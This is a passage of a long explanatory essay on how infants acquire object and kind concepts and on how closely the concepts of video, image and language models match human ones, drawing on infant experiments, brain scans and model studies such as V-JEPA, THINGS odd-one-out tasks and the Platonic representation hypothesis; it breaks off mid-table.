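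They trained V-JEPA on BabyView and tested an early stage of it on 150 pairs of simple animated scenes.

| | Whole picture right | Whole picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patches right | 47 | 24 |
| Marked patches wrong | 19 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Neither measure beat guessing, which would get about 75 pairs right. The whole picture got 66 right and the marked patches got 71. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed just as often before training. Accuracy was still only about 50%.

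The model trained on SAYCam got about 80% of the pairs right on scenes that tested continuity when Xu and Cai averaged its error over the whole picture, but only 54% when they looked at just the marked patches. Much of its apparent grasp of continuity must therefore have come from error elsewhere in the scene. A larger model trained on about two million online videos improved from 68% to 73% with the same change, so its error matched the location of the violations better.

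### What far more video adds

Training on more video helps, but the resulting models still don't treat hidden or solid objects as people do. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 with a sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only with the platform there, or kept falling, which is possible only through the gap. The model's error was higher on average for stopping in both settings. If the researchers had tested only the gap, they might have concluded that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported things to fall, when stopping was simply harder for it to predict. Infant researchers faced a similar problem with the rotating screen.

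Prediction error may also miss information that a model has. Hristov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on V-JEPA 2's internal state to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2, and the classifiers were right about 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reported accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for a range of video models. These methods therefore recover somewhat more information than prediction error does, but still far less than people know.

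*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) identified one cause of the problem. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns video into internal descriptions, and a predictor, which fills in the descriptions of hidden parts. Xie and Alanwar hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encoder's descriptions of a scene where the ball was still there and one where it had gone. In one version of the model, the output matched the scene with the ball better in 92% of cases at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. For a stationary ball, it did so in 13% to 41% of cases on average, depending on the version, and for a ball carried inside a moving box, it never did. Most of the newborn chicks, by contrast, found their shape after a screen had carried it away.

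The encoder's output still contained the information that the predictor failed to use. After a ball had gone into a box, a simple classifier could usually detect from that output that the ball was inside, throughout the test. Xie and Alanwar then briefly trained the predictor on artificial scenes in which balls entered boxes. After this training, it favoured the world with the ball still in the box in 100% of scenes, up from 5%.

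The extra training also raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training on similar scenes without boxes had the same effect, so a high score on that test is poor evidence of object permanence. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar continued training both parts of the model on ordinary video, with the same region hidden throughout each clip. The model then tracked a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. What a model learns about hidden objects therefore depends on which parts of the video it must predict, as well as on how much video it gets. SAYCam may contain more information about object permanence than Su and colleagues' model extracted.

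### What a successful model can prove

When a model succeeds, it shows that its kind of learning is enough for a particular ability. The Zero-shot World Model learned from 132 hours of one child's view and, given its readouts, could outline visible objects, so a nativist can no longer argue that ordinary visual experience is too poor for anyone to learn where objects end. Failure shows much less, because another learner might succeed with the same video, as the Zero-shot World Model did on physical events where V-JEPA 2 failed.

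But a successful model can't show that children learn in the same way. Infants perceive a partly hidden rod as one object by four months, and sometimes by two, whereas BabyView's recordings start at about five months and the single child's at nine. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes earlier head-camera research by Caitlin Fausey and colleagues, who found that infants gradually see fewer faces and more hands. Hands pick things up and move them, which is what a learner that relies on motion needs. A model trained on older children's video may therefore have had much better material than a two-month-old does.

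Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. Aw and colleagues found that the early layers of their model best matched early visual areas of the brain, while deeper layers matched later areas. But every model they compared had this pattern, including ones that learned by other methods. How quickly abilities emerge would be a better test, because the model yields definite predictions about it. To check them, researchers would have to give infants and models the same tests at matching stages, and Aw and colleagues say no one has developed such tests yet.

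## When do kinds appear, and what do words add?

Infants can see where a dog ends before they group it with other dogs. People who have the kind "dog" can do three things, which emerge at different ages. By three or four months, infants can tell dogs from cats by appearance. By about twelve months, they can use their knowledge of kinds to judge how many objects are present. During their second year, they become good at applying the word "dog" to dogs they have never seen before. Because these abilities appear months apart, early success at one is weak evidence that an infant has the others.

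### Cats and dogs at three months

In the early 1990s Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and colleagues showed three- and four-month-olds photographs of a dozen cats, then a new cat beside a dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, so they had formed a category that included unfamiliar cats and excluded dogs. But infants who had first seen a dozen dogs did not look longer at a cat. The dogs varied so much in appearance that most of the cats fell within their range. When the researchers chose dogs that looked more alike, infants treated the cat as new.

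The infants therefore seem to have responded to the range of appearances they had just seen rather than to two kinds they already knew. Denis Mareschal, Robert French and Quinn later got the same lopsided result from a small neural network that received only measurements of the animals, such as leg length and the distance between the ears. Quinn and Eimas reported in 1996 that infants could tell cats from dogs by the head alone but not by the body alone. An infant could do all this without expecting cats to share anything beyond their looks.

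### Brain scans at two months

Looking times can't reveal groupings that infants don't yet act on. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the brain. They scanned 130 awake two-month-olds with functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. During the scans, the infants saw pictures that grew larger, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, squirrels, trees, towels, shopping trolleys and rubber ducks. After discarding scans with too much head movement, the researchers had usable data from 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults.

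Each picture produces a pattern of stronger and weaker responses across a region of the brain. The researchers measured how closely the pattern for each picture in one infant resembled the pattern for every other picture in another infant, giving a 36-by-36 grid of similarities. They then compared this grid with ideal ones, such as a grid for categories in which two cats are alike but a cat and a towel are not. The comparison accounted for differences in the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness.

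At two months, pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns in the ventral visual cortex than pictures from different categories did. Adults use this area, on the underside of the brain, to recognise things. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things and, more weakly, large inanimate things from small ones. For each distinction, the table gives the correlation between the observed and ideal grids, where 1 is a perfect match.

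| Distinction | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

These patterns need not be concepts. An infant's brain may contain information that a researcher can recover but that never affects what the infant does, just as V-JEPA 2's encoder contained information about hidden balls that its predictor didn't use. O'Doherty and colleagues cite earlier work in which infants' looking behaviour didn't reflect the difference between animate and inanimate things until about ten months. The signal at two months was also very faint. The average similarities between infants' patterns in this area were all within 0.01 of zero, so the groupings emerged only from averages over about 14,000 pairs of scans.

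Another reason for caution is that the rubber duck's pattern fell among those of the animals at every age, including adulthood, so "animate" may mean little more here than "shaped like an animal". A neighbouring region at the side of the brain, which in adults responds more to whole objects than to scrambled ones, showed no grouping by category in the infants.

O'Doherty said in Trinity College Dublin's press release *I see a rubber duck* (2026) that two-month-olds' minds were already working out which category things belonged to. She was more careful in an interview for The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, where she asked whether infants who can distinguish a cat know what it is.

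The scans don't show that the groupings are innate either. Neural networks trained on photographs matched the infants' patterns better than untrained ones did, and so did a network trained without labels, so visual experience could produce such groupings. But two-month-olds have poor eyesight and colour vision, so O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience alone explains the groupings. They suggest that the brain starts with a rough ability to separate categories and refines it by learning, but only scans of newborns could test this directly.

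### Counting what is behind a screen

Kinds also determine what counts as one thing. You can't say how many things are in a pack of cards without knowing whether to count cards or suits. Kinds also affect how much a thing can change and still be the same thing. A plant that has doubled in size since last year may be the same plant, but a chair twice the size must be a different chair. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) proposed that infants start with only the general concept of an object, which they count and follow by its position and path. Later they acquire concepts such as "duck" and "ball", which let them use other differences to tell objects apart.

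To test this, the researchers had a toy duck come out from one side of a screen and go back, then a ball do the same on the other side. After several repetitions, they removed the screen to show either both toys or only one. Adults who see this sequence expect two toys. Infants generally prefer to look at two different toys regardless of what they expect, so the researchers checked whether the sequence weakened that preference. The table shows average looking times in seconds. The younger infants saw a duck and a ball or an elephant and a truck, while the older ones saw pairs of familiar things, such as a bottle and a ball.

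| Age and event | One toy | Two toys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, no toys beforehand | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months, toys appear in turn | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, both toys visible together first | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months, before the test | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 12 months, toys appear in turn | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The ten-month-olds who saw the toys one at a time kept their usual preference for two, as if they had learned nothing from the sequence about how many toys there were. Those who had briefly seen both toys at once lost the preference, so they could remember two objects and use that knowledge when the screen came away. The twelve-month-olds lost the preference even without seeing both toys at once.

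The younger infants had noticed that the toys were different. They looked less at a duck that appeared again and again, but kept looking when it alternated with a ball. Yet they didn't conclude that there must be two things, even when the objects were familiar or they had unlimited time to study each one.

Xu and Carey acknowledge that the twelve-month-olds may have relied on a bottle's shape rather than on recognizing it as a bottle. A later study by Xu, Carey and a colleague tried to separate these explanations. Twelve-month-olds expected two objects when the differently shaped things were of different kinds, such as a cup and a bottle, but not when both were cups. This could be evidence that infants use kinds. But Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) point out that things of different kinds also tend to differ in more ways, so infants might just need a large enough difference.

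Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, thought the task was too hard because infants have to watch one event, in which toys come and go, and then judge whether a second event, the sight of the bare stage, is consistent with it. They thought infants would find it easier to follow a single event and notice something wrong with it, such as a large ball going behind a screen and a small ball coming out the other side, when the screen is too narrow to hide both. Teresa Wilcox reported in 1999 that infants of four and a half months looked longer at events like this if the objects differed in size or shape. Infants didn't do so for differences in pattern until seven and a half months, or for differences in colour until eleven and a half months.

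These infants may have thought that there were two balls or that one ball had shrunk. Either would be odd behind a narrow screen, so the result doesn't show that they inferred two balls. Lin (2024) describes such successes as detecting an impossible change, and treats infants' failure to use the same features to tell objects apart as a separate limitation. On that reading, the two sets of results are compatible, because Xu and Carey's task requires infants to tell objects apart and noticing a change does not.

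The twelve-month rule has at least one exception. Luca Bonatti and colleagues found in 2002 that ten-month-olds expect two objects if one looks human and the other doesn't. This fits Spelke's view that infants have a separate system for agents, though infants have also studied human faces more than anything else.

### What two names do

Infants begin to understand common nouns at about the age when they pass Xu and Carey's test. In a questionnaire, parents reported that 9 of 23 ten-month-olds understood none of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book", while all 13 twelve-month-olds understood at least one. This could be a coincidence, so Fei Xu tried supplying the words. In experiments published in 2002, nine-month-olds watched two toys appear in turn while an adult named them. The infants expected two objects if they heard "a duck" and "a ball", but not if they heard "a toy" both times.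 Two different tones or two different emotional sounds did not have this effect.

Xu, Melissa Cote and Allison Baker then removed the visual difference. An adult looked into a box and said either one invented name twice or two different names. Twelve-month-olds then reached in and took out an object. Those who had heard two names kept searching the box for longer, as though they expected another object. The infants could not see inside, so they must have inferred the number of objects from the number of names.

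Names can also lead infants to group things together. Waxman (2024), in *Developmental origin of a language–cognition interface in infants*, describes experiments in which seven-month-olds saw a series of animals, such as a dog, a horse and a duck. When every animal had the same name, the infants noticed what the animals had in common and formed a category, but when each had its own name, they remembered the animals as individuals. Whether people call the family dog "Rover" or "a dog" thus affects whether an infant attends to it as an individual or as a member of a kind.

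The effect of speech at three months is much less specific. Infants of that age form categories more readily while listening to speech than to tones or to speech played backwards, but the calls of other primates work just as well. Since infants have hardly ever heard such calls, Waxman argues that experience alone cannot have created the link between these sounds and forming categories. Three-month-olds can't yet pick out words, and she thinks speech at first only makes them more alert to what they are looking at.

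Words aren't necessary to pass a test of this sort, however. Natacha Mendes, Hannes Rakoczy and Josep Call reported in 2008 that great apes who saw one food go into a box and found a different one there kept searching for the first. Names probably help infants use differences they can already see, by showing which ones matter for counting.

### Why toddlers go by shape

By about age two, children who hear a new name for an object usually extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It helps children narrow down what a new word could mean, which they must do to learn words quickly. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues asked whether children could acquire this bias by learning words.

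Researchers played with 17-month-olds, who don't yet have the shape bias, over eight weeks. The children learned four invented names, each for a pair of objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. An adult would say, for instance, "this is a zup", and put the zups in a wagon. At the end, each child saw an object and chose which of three others had the same name. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match a third of the time.

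The trained children chose the shape 88% of the time for new zups and other familiar names, and 70% of the time for objects with names they had never heard. In a second experiment the figures were 66% and 65%. The training also seems to have helped outside the laboratory, where the children learned names for objects faster than usual. The groups were small, but it is striking that training with only eight objects could make a difference.

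Another group had the same training without names. The adult said "here is one, here is another" and put both in the wagon. These children used shape to match new objects to the ones they knew, but did not extend the rule to unfamiliar objects. Smith took this to mean that the bias is about naming. Others, including Paul Bloom, hold that children care about shape because it is a good clue to a thing's kind, with or without a name.

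### How a learner can acquire an expectation

Nelson Goodman described a similar inference in the book that introduced "grue". Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour. If the first marble from the next bag is black, she will expect the rest to be black, because she has learned that the marbles in any one bag share a colour. Goodman called such a generalisation an overhypothesis. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire one by ordinary statistical inference.

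Their model learns two numbers about the bags. The first, β, is the proportion of black marbles across all the bags. The second, α, is the concentration, which is low if each bag tends to have a single colour and high if each bag has roughly the same mixture as all the others. Together they work like α imaginary marbles that the learner has already drawn from any new bag, of which αβ were black. After one real black marble, there are αβ + 1 black marbles out of α + 1, so the chance that the next one is black is

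(αβ + 1)/(α + 1)

Suppose that half of all marbles are black, so β is 0.5. The learner draws one black marble from a new bag. If she has inferred from earlier bags that α is 0.1, the chance that the next marble is black is (0.05 + 1)/(0.1 + 1) = 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. If she has inferred that α is 10, it is (5 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 6/11, or about 0.55. The same single marble raises her estimate from 0.5 to near certainty in the first case but barely changes it in the second.

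The full model weights all values of α by how well they fit the bags seen so far. After 20 bags that were each all black or all white, it predicted that about 99% of the marbles in a new bag would match the first one drawn. A simpler model with α fixed at 1 would predict 75%, no matter how many bags it had seen.

For words, each name takes the place of a bag, and shape, colour and texture each have their own α. The model learns from the zups and the other training objects that α is low for shape and high for colour and texture. A single example of a new name is therefore strong evidence about the shape of other objects with that name, but weak evidence about their colour. This holds even when the shape is new to the model. Similarly, someone who has learned that every bag has a single colour will expect a bag whose first marble is green to contain only green marbles, even if all the earlier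 marbles were black or white.

Kemp and colleagues found that the number of examples per name matters. With 64 marbles to learn from, the model's confidence that each bag has a single colour was highest when it received two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags would give no information about variety within a bag, and 32 from each of two bags would cover only two bags. Smith's training used two objects per name, which may be why so little training was enough.

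In some cases the model is surer about bags in general than about any particular bag, because weak evidence from many bags adds up. Similarly, a child might learn that objects hold together before she knows much about any one object, and psychologists who found this general expectation so early might mistake it for an innate one. This is only a suggestion, because nobody has run the model on what infants see. Such learning also couldn't explain the chicks that searched behind the correct screen after days of watching the opposite happen.

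The model's designers specified in advance that shape, colour and texture were the features to compare, so Goodman's question about which features count remains open. They also specified which objects belonged together. That may be why the model would wrongly predict that children who heard no names did as well as the others. Kemp and colleagues suggest that those children didn't realise that each pair was meant to be a category. If so, one thing children learn from a shared name is that two objects are of the same kind.

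A second version of the model had less of this help. It received two examples each of two kinds of solid object and two kinds of substance, with no hint that solids and substances were different sorts of thing. It inferred the two groups, then extended new names by shape for solids and by material for substances, as children do. Teaching this to children may be harder. When Larissa Samuelson tried to train one group of children to go by shape and another to go by material, only the shape group learned.

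### Learning words from one child's recordings

In the zup experiments, adults made it obvious which object they were naming. At home, a parent may say "ball" while the child is looking at the kitchen and the ball is under the table. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn words from what a child sees and hears at home. They used about 600,000 video frames from one of the SAYCam children, known as S, and transcripts of about 37,500 utterances that adults said to him.

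Like some of the networks trained on the chicks' images, this network learned from timing, but it matched each frame to the words spoken at the same moment. One scene in which someone says "ball" also contains a floor, a table and perhaps a cat, but over many scenes the ball appears with the word most consistently. When the researchers had the network choose which of four frames matched a word, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on utterances paired with random frames did little better than chance. Vong and Lake reported in 2025 that the result holds for all three SAYCam children and for several types of network.

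The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that nothing about children follows from this, because the network went through the recordings in shuffled order up to 400 times. He thinks children need innate knowledge of language. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) answered by training a model called BabyCL on S's recordings in chronological order. BabyCL divides the video into events of about three minutes and learns to match frames to words and to give similar descriptions to frames from the same event. It also stores earlier material and mixes it with the new.

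| Training on the recordings of S | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 57% |
| In order, with very little review | 28% |
| In order, with as much training as BabyCL | 36% |
| BabyCL | 43% |

A network can therefore learn some words without shuffling, but fewer than with it. How far this answers Bowers depends on the size of the store, which holds up to 60% of the recordings. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the video store to 12%, BabyCL scored 38%, only about a point more than ordinary review. Children also remember what they have seen, and sleeping brains replay some of it, but children do not store more than half of what they see frame by frame.

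In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) tried to make the visual part of training more lifelike too. They trained a network on S's video by having it fill in the areas that fall in the eyes' blind spots or outside central vision. It learned which words go with which things at least as well as a network that filled in random patches.

These scores mostly concern things in S's own home, so the ball in the test may be one that the network trained on, which makes them a poor measure of whether it can extend a word to new members of a kind. When Vong and colleagues used pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, the network was right only about 35% of the time, far behind a two-year-old who has just learned what a zup is. The network also had the advantage of transcripts already divided into words, while infants spend much of their first year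 learning to find the words in a stream of sound.

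## How closely do concepts in AI models match people's?

A network that learned words from one child's recordings could match "ball" to a picture, but that doesn't show what else it would group with a ball. It might group a ball with an orange because both are round, while the child groups it with a toy lorry because he plays with both. The four explanations of intuitive latents predict different amounts of agreement between a model's groupings and a person's.

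### What the four explanations predict

If evolution built the object concept into people, there is no particular reason to expect an AI system without that history to share it. Training might produce something similar that still fails at tasks infants and chicks do well, such as keeping track of hidden things. If people instead learn objects and kinds from patterns in experience, how closely an AI system's concepts match theirs should depend on its training data. A machine that learns by predicting roughly the same data a child receives should form similar latents.

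If the structure of the world makes certain latents useful for prediction, very different learners should learn similar ones, and the similarity should increase as their predictions improve. If language and needs shape concepts, a machine should share people's concepts to the extent that it learns from their words or does their tasks.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* treats latents as belonging to an environment, and this condition applies to all four predictions. Aliens who landed tomorrow might have none of our concepts for things on Earth, even if those concepts are natural latents here. According to the post, they would probably form some of the same concepts after looking around, provided that their senses picked up some of the same data.

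A language model has mostly observed text that people wrote, along with people's ratings of its answers. A toddler learns about dogs by seeing, hearing and touching them, while the model learns from sentences about dogs. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that agents can translate each other's natural latents assumes that both agents predict the same observables, so it doesn't directly apply. The people who wrote the text had also already divided the world into nouns. If a model shares the concept "dog" with people, it may have learned a division that exists in the world or only one that exists in their vocabulary.

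### Finding the odd one out

Researchers can't directly compare a person's concept of a dog with a model's, so they give both the same task and compare the answers. In the most common task, the person or model is given three things and picks the odd one out, thereby judging the other two to be the most similar pair.

The third thing provides a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third thing is a table, the tomato and milk go together because both are food. If it is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead.

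Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. They form about 1.06 billion sets of three, far too many to test. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements, about 0.44% of the total, from 12,340 people and used a program to estimate the rest. The program gives each object a weight on each of several dimensions. Weights can't be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero. The program calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the results.

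Suppose that the program has arrived at these weights:

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wine | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The tomato and milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table. The predicted chance that someone pairs two of the three objects is e raised to the power of their similarity, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three pairs. For the tomato and milk, that is 9.49/(9.49 + 1 + 1), or about 83%. If wine replaces the table and the weights stay the same, the milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5, and the chance of pairing the tomato with the milk falls to 9.49/(90.02 + 9.49 + 9.49), or about 9%.

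The program starts with random weights and adjusts them until its predictions fit the judgements. It isn't given categories such as food or drink. Researchers name each dimension afterwards by looking at which objects have the largest weights on it.

People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out, so even a perfect account of the average person would predict only about two-thirds of individual choices. Random guessing would predict one-third. A model that predicts 60% of people's choices is therefore close to the maximum.

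### Chatbots and the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5 with written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 with pictures. They collected 4.7 million judgements from each model and reduced each set to 66 dimensions, the same number as for people.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
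|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The last row shows how many dimensions recover 95% to 99% of the full set's accuracy in predicting choices. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and technology. Dimensions found only in people included red, white, black and tubular. The models had separate dimensions for some things that people seemed to group together, such as vegetables and other food.

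Two dimensions counted as a match if their correlation was above 0.4, a generous standard because at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. ChatGPT-3.5 lacked a dimension for red partly because it worked from descriptions of types of object, while people looked at particular photographs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the individual pictures brought a model's choices closer to people's. Both models are also several generations old.

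*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 models whose weights are public with people. Each model made 35,000 judgements about which of two objects was more similar to a third, drawn from a set of 128 objects in THINGS. The researchers turned each model's judgements into a map with similar objects close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit a map based on people's judgements as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

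The best predictor of a close fit was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to follow requests. This may reflect the models' ability to do the task as much as their concepts. A model without it is worse at answering questions in the required form, and erratic answers would distort its map even if its internal groupings were like a person's. Training on images as well as text gave no clear benefit, though few of the models were trained that way.

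Larger models tended to match people better, but size added little once the researchers took other features into account. Some of the public models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.4 scored much higher on a test of difficult reasoning. FastText, a far smaller system that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, also matched people notably well. Much of the human map must therefore be available from simple patterns in how people use words.

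### The same choice for different reasons

A person and a model can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Given pictures of a wolf, a fox and a teapot, a person might pick the teapot because the others are animals. An image network might pick it because the other pictures contain fur, or trees in the background. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses prompts that tell models to ignore the background, but models may not follow this instruction.

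In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind such choices. They studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they simulated the network's choice by finding which two pictures produced the most similar activity near the end of the network. They then reduced the choices to 70 dimensions and compared these with 68 dimensions for people.

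Similarities between objects in the network correlated at 0.55 with human similarities. A few individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80. One of them appeared to represent animals, but some pictures of animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Photographs of animals often include cages, so the network may have learned to treat the two alike.

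Standard ways of inspecting a network did not reveal these mismatches. When Mahner and colleagues generated images that scored as high as possible on a dimension, the images seemed to fit the names people had given it. The mismatches appeared only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

They also removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most to each choice. People relied mainly on what things are, and the network relied more on how they look. In a sizable fraction of cases, the two made the same choice based on very different dimensions. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. One of them, CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, had a smaller visual bias.

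A high overall score doesn't establish that each of a model's dimensions matches a human concept. A dimension for "animals and cages" gives the right answer for most photographs of animals, so it can raise the score almost as much as a dimension for animals would. But someone using it to detect animals could get a false positive from a picture of an empty zoo, because it also responds to cages.

### Finding the birds but not the most typical bird

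Kinds have boundaries, and some of their members are more typical than others. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both aspects. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s studies of people, and examined the lists of numbers that more than 40 models use to represent each item.

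First, the researchers had a program sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between the clusters and the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. In one model the researchers followed through training, most of the agreement appeared within the first tenth of training.

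The models matched people less well on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item was to its category name inside each model, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, and BERT's was 0.38. The models therefore contained a good deal of information about which things are birds but much less about which birds are typical, at least as measured by these distances. Models could store typicality in other ways, and asking them to rate the birds might have given a different result.

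Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, while people keep more meaning. Their score adds complexity and distortion, and lower is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, measured inside the model.

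Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 6 and the seal at 7.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 5.17 | 5.98 |

People use the second grouping, which scores far worse. But the distances come from the model, and the clustering program is designed to find groups with low distortion by those distances. Human categories would look inefficient on this measure even if they were an excellent summary of what people know about birds. The finding about typicality is more useful because it compares the models with people's ratings.

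### Lizards that resemble plants

Image networks have particular trouble with broad distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), introduced three kinds of odd-one-out question. The first compared very different things, the second compared things within one category, and the third tested where one category ends and another begins.

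| Question | Networks' agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36% to 57% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46% to 63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70% to 94% | 89% |

The networks did best at boundaries, especially those trained on category labels or on matching pictures to captions. The networks did worst on questions such as whether a dog belongs with a fish rather than with something inanimate. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two newer systems that handle both images and text, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks.

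Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained one network to imitate human judgements from THINGS and used it to label a much larger set of pictures. After further training on those labels, the other networks agreed with people on 66% to 69% of the broad questions. They could exceed the 62% agreement between people because the researchers compared them with the majority's answer, which is more stable than any one person's.

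The retrained networks also got better at learning a category from one labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons. Human groupings evidently help with this, but the new categories were also human ones. Predictions that don't depend on human labels, such as which animals can catch the same disease, would better test whether those groupings reflect the structure of the world.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

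Models can also be compared with one another, and if the world favours certain latents, good models should become more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that this is already happening, with models trained on pictures and models trained on text converging on the same statistical account of the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

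Huh and colleagues' main test used captioned pictures. For each one, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated the fraction of items that appeared in both lists. Better language models tended to overlap more with the image models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, compared with 1 for identical lists and roughly 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand pictures. The researchers asked whether 0.16 showed strong agreement obscured by noise or a poor match with much left to explain.

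Later work has defended and qualified the idea. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gathers evidence from brain recordings, studies of smell and several kinds of model, and argues that items cluster in similar ways across them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but models trained on pictures and on text still had similar sets of neighbours for each item. On this evidence, two models may both place dogs close to wolves but differ in how far they place dogs from teapots.

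Models could also converge on one another without converging on people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), the size and design of image networks had almost no effect on how well they matched human judgements, while their training data and task mattered much more. If size alone brought models closer to the one best description of the world, and people already used that description, larger networks should have matched people better.

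### Convergence from the world or from people

Even when models really do converge, they may agree because the world they describe has a definite structure, or because they all learned from people. Du and colleagues suggest that the similarity between their models and people goes beyond patterns in the data, but their comparison can't establish this because ChatGPT-3.5 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. FastText's good score suggests that a model could match people fairly closely by learning word patterns alone.

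The retrained image networks show that human data can produce convergence. Before they were retrained on human judgements, networks with different training tasks organised the pictures in quite different ways, but afterwards they were much more alike. The pictures and the world behind them had not changed, so the shared human judgements must have made the networks more similar.

Human influence also remains when comparing pictures with text, because people decide what to photograph, center it in the frame and write captions about the parts that interest them. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* finds that people judge similarities among scenes similarly whether they look at photographs or read descriptions of them. A model trained on either source could therefore inherit some of the same human emphasis.

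Chess provides a cleaner test because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In a 2022 study, Thomas McGrath and colleagues recovered many human chess concepts from its internal state, including the balance of material and threats to the king. AlphaZero could not have copied these from people, so the rules and the aim of winning must have favoured them. However, the researchers chose which concepts to look for, and AlphaZero may not rely on them when it plays. Chess is also a small domain with exact rules and a single goal, so the study shows that convergence without human data is possible, but not how much to expect for everyday concepts such as "dog".

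### Which latents should models share with people?

How closely a model's concepts match people's depends on what the model has observed, because latents belong to an environment. The table separates models trained on unlabeled video from models trained on human text.

| Latent | Overlap for video models | Overlap for text models | Basis |
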